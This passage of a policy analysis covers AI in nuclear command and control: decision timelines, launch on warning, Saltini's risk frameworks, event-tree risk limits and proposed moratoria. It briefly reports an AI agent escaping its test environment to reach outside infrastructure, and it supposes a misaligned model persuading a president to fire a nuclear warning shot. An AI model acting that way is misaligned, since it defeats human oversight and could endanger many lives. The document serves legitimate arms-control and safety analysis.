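The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the flight time of long-range missiles from Russia to the United States at about 30 minutes, and perhaps half that for missiles from submarines closer to the American coast. The 12 minutes in the example are therefore plausible for a submarine attack, after allowing for the time needed to detect it and to launch the defender's own missiles.

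Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary widely, partly because analysts allow different amounts of time for the other steps. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of less than 10 minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite a maximum of 12 minutes, while a timeline published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative leaves the president 2 to 3 minutes at best.

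Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, set out a detailed sequence for a Russian missile attack. In Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the steps are as follows, counted from the Russian launch:

1. At minute 1, a satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust.
2. By minute 4, warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America is under threat.
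3. From minute 4 to 9, staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach.
4. From minute 9 to 10, the head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options.
5. From minute 10 to 17, the president deliberates. Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15.
6. From minute 17 to 22, the president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it and the crews authenticate it.
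7. From minute 22 to 27, the land-based missiles leave their silos. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

The first assessment takes 3 minutes here, as in the worked example. If AI cut it to 1 minute and the other early steps started 2 minutes earlier, the president would start deliberating at minute 8 and have 9 minutes instead of 7. But the radars would still detect nothing before minute 10, because faster software doesn't bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner. Both extra minutes would therefore come before the independent evidence arrived.

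Those minutes could still be useful, because an earlier alert would give senior advisers longer to join the emergency conference, which Blair notes they sometimes fail to do in time. But connecting people by phone takes longer than the initial assessment, so better telephone procedures might help as much as better analysis.

Speed can also reduce accuracy. Blair says a missile's engines burn for 4 to 7 minutes, so a system that reports one minute after detection has tracked less of the flight than a team that reports after three. The 2011 instruction reflects a similar trade-off. According to Hayes, it allows more false reports in regional warning, where short-range missiles leave troops little time to react, but requires warning of a strategic attack to be unambiguous. An AI system that met the regional standard faster might not be reliable enough to warn a president of a strategic attack.

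Saving 2 minutes might achieve little in a submarine attack. In Blair's sequence, the president must begin giving the order about 10 minutes before the first warheads explode. If the missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, he would have to begin at minute 5, when staff may still be trying to reach him. Even if AI saved 2 minutes, the briefing would not start until minute 7. The United States would need much shorter procedures, or would have to retaliate with forces that survived the attack.

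### How conventional weapons could lead to launch on warning

The deadline exists because a government wants to be able to fire its missiles before an attack destroys them. American planners accepted it long before modern AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) explains that the United States put its land-based missiles on high alert after improvements in Soviet missiles made them vulnerable, and that this required a very fast process for assessing warnings and deciding to launch. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that a Strategic Air Command history in 1968 already described firing on warning as "the best military answer" to a possible Soviet submarine attack on missile silos. The Carter and Reagan administrations later added such options to the US nuclear war plan.

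The Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that this time pressure could lead a president either to fail to respond to a real attack or to retaliate after a false alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch options reply that the president can always wait for more information and would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Critics would rather remove these options so that the president has to wait.

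Saltini describes how AI could lead more states to adopt launch on warning, even if no nuclear command system uses it. Suppose a country relies on 50 mobile missile launchers hidden in forests. It can wait after a warning because enough of them should survive to retaliate. A rival then uses AI to find the launchers in satellite images and target them with conventional missiles. If the country's leaders fear losing the whole force, they may plan to launch as soon as they detect an attack. Their time to deliberate would fall from days to minutes.

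SIPRI (2025) raises the same concern about autonomous systems that could attack an adversary's nuclear forces. Even a system that does not work very well could raise this concern if the adversary fears that it might work. This also complicates one benefit Saltini mentions, using AI to track submarines, because better tracking could give one side earlier warning while making the other doubt that its submarines would survive.

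Still, instead of adopting launch on warning, the country could build more launchers, use decoys or move weapons to sea. Launching on warning would also offer little protection against an attack that its sensors could not detect. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably go undetected throughout their flight. Against conventional weapons of that kind, a frightened government might have to either act on even weaker signs of an attack or abandon launch on warning and protect its forces in other ways.

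Saltini cites analysts and governments who say China may be moving towards launch on warning. She does not attribute this to AI, and the American history shows that having vulnerable missiles is enough reason for a state to adopt the posture. The AI in her argument would also mainly recognise targets and combine sensor data, so keeping language models out of NC3 would not prevent this form of time pressure.

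### Gryazin's case for putting time back

In his July 2026 commentary for the European Leadership Network, written after the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, Gryazin calls time the most valuable resource in a nuclear crisis. He wants governments to "deliberately reintroduce time into nuclear decision-making", mainly through de-alerting, hotlines, regular military dialogue and advance notice of exercises. Governments could take many of these steps without waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

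De-alerting means making nuclear weapons slower to launch. Brown and Lewis list proposed methods such as covering missile silos with several metres of soil, removing guidance units or storing warheads away from their missiles. In the worked timeline, a missile that takes hours to prepare can't be launched within 12 minutes, so leaders would no longer have to decide whether to launch before impact.

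However, the forces must be able to survive the attack. A well-known objection, which Gryazin does not discuss, is that in a worsening crisis both sides might rush to make their weapons ready again, and each would have a reason to strike before the other had finished. Brown and Lewis therefore prefer to change the president's instructions to the military. Planners would have to assume that retaliation might come days after an attack, while some forces, such as submarines, stayed on alert. Blair's sequence gives this idea some support, since its American submarines start firing only after the first Russian warheads have exploded.

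A hotline is more useful in the hours or days before an alarm than during one, because four minutes is barely enough for a call between two presidents, and an attacker could lie. Advance notice of an exercise or launch can keep an alarm from being taken seriously, but only if it reaches the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Russia reportedly mistook an American-Norwegian research rocket for a missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the case used to command nuclear weapons. By the usual account, Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

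All these measures would be worth considering even without generative AI. Gryazin acknowledges this when he describes them as products of decades of nuclear diplomacy that need updating. His proposed updates include hotline procedures for AI-related incidents and cyber disruption, and notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Most of these address automation and cyberattacks in general. But generative AI strengthens the case for secure hotlines, because a leader who receives a convincing fake video of a rival making a threat needs a reliable way to ask whether it is real.

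Gryazin also supports fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The United States began one in December 1990. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* points out that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. AI gives reviewers new things to test, including whether someone could corrupt a model's data or outputs and whether people can still override the model.

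His minimum conditions for using AI assessments respond more directly to generative AI. Decision-makers must:

- know when AI has generated an assessment;
- be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels;
- have the authority and the time to disregard it.

A label would be particularly useful for text from language models, which can look just like an officer's writing. But if models helped to write most reports, nearly every assessment would carry the label and leaders might stop noticing it. Marking the claims that rest on AI alone would be more informative. The specialists at the Pugwash meeting also wanted decision-makers to have independent assessments, which they could use to challenge the AI.

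A president with four minutes to decide could read a label on a model's output and reject the advice, but he could hardly question the model's assumptions. His staff would have to do most of that questioning before the crisis. Giving leaders enough time is the hardest condition to meet, and it depends mostly on the older measures. Labelling does not give a president more time, but one who is prepared to retaliate days later would have time to get the output checked.

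## Judging which uses are too risky

Staff cannot and need not check every AI output with equal care. Software that picks a slow route for a routine message causes a short delay, but a false report of incoming missiles could start a war. In her November 2023 report, Saltini proposes a framework for sorting uses of AI in NC3 by risk. She presents it as an initial concept that the P5 could develop into thresholds, and as the basis for her recommended halt on high-risk models.

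### The 2023 framework

Saltini separates technological risk, which depends on the model, from integration risk, which depends on what a government uses the model for. Technological risk covers five properties:

- transparency, or how well people can understand the way the model reaches its conclusions;
- generalisability, or how well it adapts to different tasks and subjects;
- performance, or how well it does those tasks, as measured by benchmarks;
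- scalability, or how much it improves with more parameters, training data and computing power;
- reliability, which includes hallucination, weak cyber security and misalignment.

Integration risk depends partly on the area of use, which Saltini sorts into four levels of impact:

| Impact | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, optimising communication paths, training |
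| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Whether a use is too risky also depends on the degree of autonomy. Light automation performs a single task. A semi-autonomous system automates part of the work but leaves crucial decisions to people, and a fully autonomous system decides and acts without them.

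The ratings for area and autonomy overlap, because autonomous retaliation is fully autonomous by definition and so gets the worst rating twice for the same feature. Saltini describes autonomy in terms of how much human supervision a system has, but she defines light automation by the number of tasks. A program that only sounds an alarm would count as light automation even if nobody supervised it.

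### Four uses compared

The table applies the framework to four possible uses. Saltini rates only the areas, and the other entries are based on her definitions as far as those allow.

| Use | Technological risk | Area | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model suggests options in a crisis | High | High | Semi-autonomous | High risk |
| Software optimises communication paths | Varies | Low | Varies | Low risk if there is a backup |
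| Vision model looks for launch preparations in satellite images | Varies | High, but moderate as sensor analysis | Light | Unclear |
| Language model summarises intelligence outside NC3 | High | No category | Light | None |

The framework works best for a language model that suggests options to a leader, because nearly every entry indicates high risk and no scoring system is needed. The model is opaque, can be used for almost any task and sometimes produces false information, and Saltini identifies this use as high impact. If the leader makes the final decision, the system stays out of the worst category for autonomy, but its advice still reaches the leader at the point where it could do the most harm.

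Communication software chooses which satellite link, cable or radio channel carries a message. Saltini gives it a low rating, which seems right for opacity, since staff can see whether a message arrived without knowing why the software chose its route. But if the software sends a missile warning over a dead link and nothing resends it, the leader could lose most of the time available to decide. The low rating therefore makes sense only if there is another route, and the 2023 framework has no entry for backups.

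The vision model is harder to classify. It would search satellite images for signs such as fuel trucks beside a missile or launchers leaving their shelters. Identifying launch preparations is a high-impact use on Saltini's list, but it also involves analysing sensor data, which she rates as moderate. She adds that using an opaque vision model prone to hallucination to analyse satellite images would be high risk. This leaves unclear how a government should rate an opaque model with a good test record.

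A false report of launch preparations could tempt a government to strike first, which supports the higher rating. The lower rating is also defensible, because an analyst can often recheck the image and order another, while officers who receive a false report of missiles in flight have only minutes. The list does not name the detection of missiles in flight. It seems to belong under sensor data analysis, so the faulty detector in Saltini's Taipei scenario would have only a moderate impact rating. A halt limited to the areas with the highest ratings might therefore leave out the system in the scenario she used to argue for a halt.

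The framework does not cover the intelligence summary because its list of areas includes only uses inside NC3. This omission matters because a false claim in such a summary, like the invented submarine patrol discussed earlier, could make officials more likely to believe a false alarm.

### Missing weights and the problem of performance

In 2023 Saltini wrote that the P5 could turn the framework into a scoring system, but she proposed no scores or weights. The choice of formula could change which uses a halt would cover.

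Suppose a defence ministry rates technological risk from 1 to 5 and impact from 1 to 4. A chatbot that writes training exercises scores 5 for technology and 1 for impact, while a simple, well-tested program that identifies launch preparations scores 2 and 3. The chatbot is riskier if the ministry adds the scores (6 to 5), but the other program is riskier if it multiplies them (6 to 5). Saltini stresses that risk depends heavily on the area of use. Although she does not say so herself, this is a reason to multiply, because a low impact score then limits the result even when the technological risk is high.

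High performance is an odd parameter of risk. Saltini explains that as models grow and perform better, they "introduce unique risks". This is partly right, since people tend to trust a model that usually succeeds, and governments may give it more important work. But if the job stays the same, better performance means fewer errors. If two detectors were identical except that one caught 90% of test launches and the other 99%, with no more false alarms, a scoring system that counted performance as a risk would rate the worse one as safer. It would be better to count accuracy at the assigned job as reducing risk, and to count the danger of excessive trust under the heading of human control.

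Scalability is also difficult to score. A model with fixed parameters does not improve after installation, so its scalability is of little use for predicting how often it will fail. It is more useful for estimating how different the next version might be, and therefore how soon a government would have to repeat the assessment.

Adding up the five properties would also count some weaknesses more than once, since reliability, according to Saltini, is closely related to performance and transparency. The framework does not require an estimate of how often a system fails in its intended use. Tests under realistic conditions could provide one, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes such tests for US agencies.

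### The 2025 revision

In her 2025 brief, Saltini reorganises the assessment around three variables:

1. The technology, including its vulnerabilities, robustness, reliability, capability and efficiency.
2. The role of the AI, within NC3 or in systems beside it.
3. The level of human control and redundancy, meaning other systems that can do or check the same work.

This fixes several problems. An assessor can now weigh a model's capability and efficiency alongside its vulnerabilities, and so give it credit for doing its job well. The assessor can also take account of the intelligence summary and the backup that the communication software needs. Saltini still gives no scale for any of the variables, although she says their interaction could be used to quantify the risks.

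Redundancy can determine whether a system is too risky. Saltini thinks a black-box vision model could be beneficial with a backup and other safeguards, but it becomes high risk in early warning if nothing verifies its output. She expects AI to be most useful in narrow functions that have redundancy and oversight "by design". A government would then have to plan the independent check before installing the model, rather than rely on an officer to notice an error.

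Saltini describes redundancy as a way for the whole system to keep working when one part fails. The kind of redundancy a system needs depends on how it fails. A spare computer can take over after a crash, but it won't help when the first computer is running normally and reporting missiles that do not exist. Detecting that error requires a second source to compare with the first.

Adding a third sensor to the earlier two-sensor example would catch most of the attacks that the two sensors miss. If the three sensors err independently and an alarm requires any two to agree, they miss about 0.03% of attacks instead of about 2%. False alarms remain rare, at about 3 days in 100 million.

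Redundancy takes more time for written assessments. Someone could read all the original intelligence reports and write a separate summary, but that would use up the time the model was supposed to save. Checking one summary in ten would be quicker and would show how often the model makes mistakes, but it would not catch mistakes in the other nine.

Human control is the hardest part of the third variable to rate. SIPRI notes that states lack a shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control", so different governments' scores might not be comparable. One government might give a system the top score because an officer has to approve its output, while another might require the officer to see the raw data as well.

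### Systems beside NC3

Saltini includes adjacent systems, so she also covers malfunctions and manipulated data in intelligence platforms and conventional forces that could affect NC3. She mentions a similar danger in arms control, where faulty data could lead one state to believe another had violated an agreement.

It is hard to decide which uses a rule should cover, because almost anything a president reads could affect a nuclear decision, including a machine translation of a foreign leader's speech. Covering all of it would be unworkable, but a rule limited to systems labelled as nuclear would miss intelligence summaries. A practical compromise would be to start with the assessments that reach the people who judge warnings or advise on nuclear use, then work backwards to find which ones rely on AI. This would cover a daily summary of submarine movements and leave out most office software.

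Technical barriers can help with only some kinds of spill-over. Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, calls for layered "firebreaks" that stop AI tools from reaching data or functions beyond their authorised role. He cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and accessed outside infrastructure, but notes that this does not show a language model could penetrate nuclear command. A firebreak could stop an intelligence model from connecting to a warning system, but it could not stop an officer from reading a false claim in the model's summary and recalling it later, because the officer is authorised to read the summary.

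The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, uses "firebreak" more broadly, for any specific measure that could prevent the worst harms. It covers "nuclear or nuclear-adjacent" computer systems and treats the promise to keep a human in the loop as necessary but insufficient. The partners plan to draw up a menu of safeguards, test them in tabletop exercises for the American case and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the safeguards would work there. This could provide a way to decide what to do about a use once someone has rated it, which Saltini's framework lacks.

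### Can any design rule out catastrophe?

Saltini bases her 2025 thresholds on the principle that "a failure of AI should never result in catastrophic consequences". Elsewhere she words the principle differently, saying that an AI failure must not lead to miscalculation or raise the risk of catastrophe.

Nobody can guarantee that the first version, taken literally, will be met, because any AI that influences a nuclear decision has some chance of failing at the same time as everything meant to correct it. Nuclear warning systems could not meet this standard before AI either, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed.

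On a more modest reading, no single AI failure should be enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers use similar rules for aircraft and reactors, and a government could apply this one without knowing any probabilities. It would trace each AI output to the decisions it could affect and ask what would correct a false one. The language model that suggests options would fail if its advice reached the president without review by anyone who had seen the underlying reports. The vision model would pass if analysts always examined the images themselves before reporting launch preparations. But the rule does not distinguish good checks from poor ones, and an adversary may be able to corrupt both the model and its backup.

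The second version depends on what the risk is compared with. It is more useful to compare the whole command system with AI to the same system without it. Comparing an AI system that fails with one that works would exclude nearly every use, because the failing system is almost always more dangerous. Suppose tired officers pass on four false alarms every 1,000 years. With AI assistance they pass on two, but the AI causes one new false alarm, so the total falls to three. A rule against any miscalculation caused by an AI failure would still forbid the new system, and a government that followed the rule strictly would have to keep the more dangerous one.

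### Saltini and Pan's numerical limit

One option is to regulate the total risk and let each government decide how to limit it. Saltini and Pan (2024) propose this in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, which the national security website War on the Rocks published on 6 December 2024, two months before the ELN republished Saltini's brief. Yanliang Pan is a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

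They suggest that states adopt the general goal that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then set measurable objectives, such as keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The United States and China would agree on objectives first and bring in other states later.

The model for this is the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators at first required specific safety features without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 began to estimate those probabilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded this work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 it had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must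 open above 5,000 feet, either by ripcord or automatically.

Saltini and Pan prefer this to what they call prescriptive commitments, such as keeping a human in the loop or excluding certain advanced models. A state can keep such a commitment and still run a high risk of accidental launch, and new technology may fail in ways its drafters did not foresee. This criticism applies to the kind of halt that Saltini herself had proposed a year earlier.

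The proposed method for calculating the risk is an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and follows the possible consequences. In the example, an AI system hallucinates threat data. A redundant system may correct the error, or officers may catch it by checking the original data. If both fail, the error passes up the chain and someone formulates a strike recommendation based on it. The table adds the leader's decision as a further step and uses invented numbers.

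| Step | Chance | Cumulative risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports an attack that is not happening | Once in 10 years | 1 in 10 |
| Redundant system fails to correct the report | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Officers fail to catch the error | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

This system's risk would be ten times the proposed limit, even before adding the risks from other kinds of failure. The result also depends on using the right probability at each step. Officers may catch nine out of ten false reports in general, but only half of those convincing enough to get past the redundant system. The risk would then be 1 in 200,000 per year, or fifty times the limit.

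Nobody could confirm from experience that a state had met the limit. No accidental nuclear launch has happened since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. By the rule of three, those 77 years show with 95% confidence only that the average risk was below about 4% per year. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000,000 would take about 30 million years without a launch. A state would instead have to calculate the risk from estimates for each step that could lead to a launch. Tests could supply some of those estimates, but the chance that a frightened president orders a launch would be little more than a guess.

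Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such calculations handle human behaviour and organisational culture poorly, so they would keep defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that are very unlikely to fail together. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is reasonable if governments publish their uncertainty with the result. An official figure of 1 in 10,000,000 based on guesses would create the same false sense of security that they object to in that promise.

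The suggested limit may also be too high. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a risk just below that limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million per year. That is close to what the 1986 benchmark allowed for a large release from a single reactor, although a nuclear war could kill far more people.

The word "accidental" also makes the limit less suited to misalignment than to hallucination. A launch ordered in response to missiles that a model invented clearly counts as accidental, as the event tree shows. But if a misaligned model persuaded a president to fire a nuclear warning shot, he would give the order deliberately, possibly without any false data, so a government could easily leave the case out of its count.

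States would also struggle to check one another's figures. Saltini and Pan argue that prescriptive rules are very hard to verify because AI is intangible, but an outsider would need even more information to verify a probability. A convincing event tree for a warning system would show the system's weakest checks, which no government wants to reveal to a rival. The United States and China could compare methods more easily than figures, and Saltini and Pan recommend that the two countries lead research on those methods.

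Event trees are more useful for comparing designs than for proving that one meets the limit. In the version where convincing reports fool the officers half the time, halving the AI's rate of false reports would halve the risk. Giving the officers an independent source, so that they again caught nine out of ten errors, would cut the risk to a fifth. The independent source would remain the better choice whatever the chance that the leader orders a launch, as long as that chance is the same in both designs.

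## The call for a moratorium and the limits proposed since

An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command has to specify which states it binds, which systems it covers and when it ends. Saltini called for a moratorium twice in 2023, in her July commentary and her November report, but specified these terms differently each time. The ELN's web page for the report has a third version of when the moratorium would end.

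### Versions of the halt

| Text | Who is bound | What they stop | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary, July 2023 | All nine nuclear-armed states, or at least the P5 | Putting neural networks into critical NC3 systems | Stated three ways, from full explainability to "substantial improvements" |
| Report, November 2023 | The P5 | Putting LLMs and other foundation models into the NC3 areas with the highest integration risks | The models become "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved |
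| ELN web page for the report | The P5 | Putting high-risk AI models into NC3 | States agree on a comprehensive risk framework |

An agreement that leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan is easier to reach, but it would require China, for example, to stop while India remained free to continue.

The commentary is inconsistent about when the moratorium should end. Saltini first says it should last until the technology is fully explainable and its limitations are solved. Later she says it should last until states have explored and reduced the risks and introduced formal regulations. Near the end of the commentary, she says either agreed criteria for using neural networks or substantial improvements in their interpretability and reliability would be enough to lift it.

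These conditions could produce opposite results. Suppose that in 2028 the P5 agree on a framework that lets language models summarise sensor reports but not suggest nuclear options, and that the models are no easier to interpret than they are today. The halt would end under the condition on the ELN's page for Saltini's report, but it would continue, perhaps forever, under the condition in the report itself.

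The condition on the web page is also a problem because states would use the same framework to decide which models are high-risk. If they waited for it before stopping anything, the halt would end as soon as they knew what it covered. They would need a provisional list, and the report provides one by naming LLMs and other foundation models.

Saltini also doesn't say what should happen to models states have already installed. A halt on new installations would let early adopters keep their systems while stopping more cautious rivals from catching up. If the halt also required states to remove existing models, each state would have to reveal what it had. This question matters more now than in 2023 because STRATCOM already describes AI as integral to its mission.

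### The argument for a shared halt

The argument in both texts has roughly these steps:

1. Deep-learning models have faults that nobody can yet remove or reliably limit.
2. In critical NC3 functions, those faults could help to cause a nuclear war, which no state wants.
3. Rivalry may push states to install the models before they are ready.
4. A shared halt would reduce that pressure and give governments time to study the models and agree on rules.
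5. The nuclear powers should therefore stop together.

Saltini accepts that decision-makers in the P5 appear to understand the dangers of untested AI, but argues that rivalry could still lead them to adopt it, whether to gain an early advantage or for fear of falling behind. She therefore wants an agreement instead of simply advising each government to be careful.

Saltini's evidence for this is mixed. She found that all five states worry that adversaries will be first to put advanced AI into their armed forces, and that Russia considers investment in military AI necessary to stay competitive. Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander, who said in 2024 that advanced AI provides "decision advantage". But Saltini also cites experts who think AI is entering nuclear systems more slowly than other military systems because it is unpredictable and opaque. Chinese analysts call the technology immature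 for nuclear decision support, and Saltini says the French mainly worry that other nuclear powers will rely on it too much. Most of the evidence of competition concerns military AI in general, and she gives no example of a state that rushed an unready model into NC3.

States may also be less likely to race to adopt AI in nuclear warning than in drones, because a warning system that reports nonexistent attacks endangers the state that installed it, whatever its rivals are doing. A drone that sometimes fails can still help its owner win a battle.

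How much a halt would help depends on what each state would do without one. The table simplifies this to two states, each deciding whether to install a model.

| If the rival waits, a state would | If the rival installs, it would | What a halt would need |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Install | Checks strong enough to deter cheating |
| Wait | Install | Confidence that the rival is waiting |
| Wait | Wait | No agreement, since each can stop alone |

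States drawn by the early advantage that Saltini describes would belong in the top row, and states that fear falling behind would belong in the middle row. If states are strongly drawn to an early advantage, a voluntary halt is unlikely to last. A halt that nobody can check is most likely to last in the middle row, where governments would prefer to wait but do not trust one another to do so.

### The 1992 halt to nuclear testing

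Saltini cites the American moratorium on nuclear tests, which began in 1992, as a precedent. She says it allowed the United States to re-examine its practices and led to more computer simulation and subcritical testing, which involves no nuclear explosion. This, she says, made it easier for the country to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

Part of this analogy applies, because a halt on one activity can leave room for research by other means. A defence ministry could measure how often a language model makes mistakes by running it on recorded warning data. If officers on duty didn't see the results, no nuclear decision would depend on them. Saltini doesn't say whether such tests would count as integration. An agreement should allow them, since otherwise states would struggle to gather the evidence they need to end the halt.

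The analogy fails because violations would be harder to detect. Seismic stations in other countries can record an underground nuclear explosion, but a language model in a command centre produces no comparable signal. Its owner can also install, remove or replace it in an afternoon, so an inspection would not show what was running the next day.

The United States could also judge fairly accurately what it would lose by stopping nuclear tests, because it had carried out more than a thousand by 1992. Governments know much less about what a language model would add to NC3. They would lose little from a halt if the benefits turned out to be small, but a general who expects enormous benefits will resist it.

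The American halt also began as a national decision rather than an agreement among the P5, so it supports unilateral restraint more directly than the joint moratorium Saltini wants.

Even a halt that other countries can monitor, such as the one on nuclear testing, needs continued political support. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* lists China, Russia and the United States among nine states whose failure to ratify the test-ban treaty is keeping it from entering into force. It also describes the norm against testing as at risk, partly because President Trump has threatened to resume tests.

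### Objections and replies

Some of the strongest support for the objection about verification comes from Saltini, who concedes in the 2025 brief that there would be no simple way to confirm that humans have the final say on nuclear use, even if all five states promised it. Checking whether a model helped write the advice those humans received would be at least as hard, and satellites can't show who or what drafted a president's briefing. Kimball's proposed freeze on the number of strategic launchers, by contrast, would cover things that satellites can photograph, such as missile silos. He puts the American and Russian totals at fewer than 800 each and the Chinese total at about 550, and he thinks states could verify a freeze fairly easily by remote means.

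This problem is worse because the United States publishes more about its nuclear forces than Russia or China does, so it might fear that they could detect its violations more easily than it could detect theirs. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends independent audits and regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations. These measures would not catch a government determined to cheat, but they could reassure governments that were willing to wait if others did. Violations would also be hard to detect under promises of human control, so this objection gives states no reason to prefer those promises to a moratorium.

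Unclear definitions are another difficulty. Participants in Saltini's 2023 workshop described general confusion among arms control specialists about what AI is and how its different types might affect NC3. SIPRI reports that the lack of a shared understanding of basic terms still hinders the development of norms. If a manufacturer replaced the noise filter in an early-warning radar with a small neural network, the July version of the halt would probably forbid the change, while the November version would allow it. Under both versions, it is unclear how to treat a foundation model that engineers have cut down and retrained for a single narrow task.

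One reply is to define the limit by function. Kimball, for example, proposes that states not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans. Such a rule would still apply when engineers invented new types of model. But the superpowers automated parts of missile targeting during the Cold War, so negotiators would still have to decide which software counts as AI.

The condition that models be entirely interpretable and free of technological risks may never be met. Interpretability research has advanced since 2023, but the largest models are still far from fully explained, and no complex technology is free of risk. In 2025 Saltini herself expected that progress might solve some problems while creating others that nobody can yet predict. The moratorium would continue indefinitely if every new risk extended it.

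Supporters could reply that an indefinite halt is acceptable when a mistake could be so destructive. Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote for the Arms Control Association that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. Under this principle, those who want to install a model must show that it is safe enough. Shanahan was not endorsing Saltini's moratorium, but his point could justify a long halt. However, if the condition for ending a halt cannot be met, it would be more honest to call it a ban. States might accept a pause because they expected it to end, then abandon it when they realised it would not.

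Under the shorter route, agreed criteria alone would end the halt, so the P5 could write lenient ones and proceed with models that are no safer than before. A better condition would require both an agreed standard and evidence that a particular system meets it in its intended use.

Saltini expects governments to object that a halt would slow their technological progress and deny them an advantage over their adversaries. She replies that these perceived advantages are already speeding up military use of AI and could lead to premature deployment. This is a fair answer on competition, and if rivals also stop, none falls behind.

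The call for a moratorium doesn't answer the concern that a halt would also delay improvements in safety. Saltini's 2023 report cites Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, as well as Philip Reiner, Alexa Wehsener and M. Nina Miller, among analysts who see both strategic benefits and substantial risks in advanced AI. None of them were responding to the moratorium, which she proposed later. If AI could help tired officers recognise false alarms, keeping it out would forgo that benefit even if every state complied. The November version reduces this problem because it covers only the riskiest models and uses. A government could still use AI to monitor equipment or train staff, and could test other applications outside the live system.

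### Thresholds in place of a halt

In the 2025 brief, Saltini still considers current deep-learning models unfit for the nuclear domain, but she does not use the word "moratorium". She now recommends thresholds based on the risk of each use and an international dialogue led by the European Union.

She doesn't explain the change. The audience may be part of the reason, since the EU cannot order nuclear powers to stop and France is its only member with nuclear weapons. Two months before the ELN republished the brief, Saltini and Pan had also criticised rules that exclude particular kinds of model.

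Under a moratorium, governments would stop installing models first and then work out which uses are safe. Thresholds are more flexible, but they don't prevent premature adoption while governments negotiate the limits, which might take many years.

Saltini proposes that the EU first get the P5, and eventually the other four nuclear-armed states, to recognise that some of the risks could be catastrophic. The EU could set up a task force on AI and nuclear weapons and take its findings to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. It could also submit a working paper to the NPT review process and fund research on how different models might contribute to escalation.

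The REAIM summits had already shown how hard it would be for all the nuclear powers to agree even on human control. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a non-binding document calling for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States supported it, but China took part without signing. In 2023 the United States had removed similar wording from its own declaration on military AI. According to confidential American sources cited by Saltini, some non-nuclear states feared that the wording might appear to legitimise nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear weapons could raise the same objection to a moratorium that specified which AI may assist in the use of such weapons.

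### What governments did with the idea

In 2023 Saltini hoped the NPT's preparatory meetings would lead to discussion of a moratorium at the 2026 Review Conference. She had some reason for optimism, because the draft final document of the 2022 conference included a commitment to more dialogue on emerging technologies, and no state had objected to that paragraph.

The 2026 review conference did not adopt a halt. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

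AI did not cause the failure. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a dispute over Iran "a very important reason" for it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) also reports that the single paragraph naming Iran quickly became the official explanation.

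Even without that dispute, the conference would not have said anything about AI in nuclear command, because negotiators had removed the subject from the final draft. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that several states thought an early draft did too little about it. According to a single news report, from InDepthNews, Russia alone had opposed the wording in earlier drafts. That objection would be notable because Russia said in its national report to the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive part in its nuclear forces.

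The UN General Assembly had gone somewhat further in December 2025, when its resolution 80/23, quoted by Kimball, urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that keep AI-equipped command systems under human control and prevent them from starting a nuclear decision on their own. The resolution assumes that states may put AI into those systems, so it does not support a halt. Publishing such policies could still help with definitions, because governments would have to explain what they mean by control.

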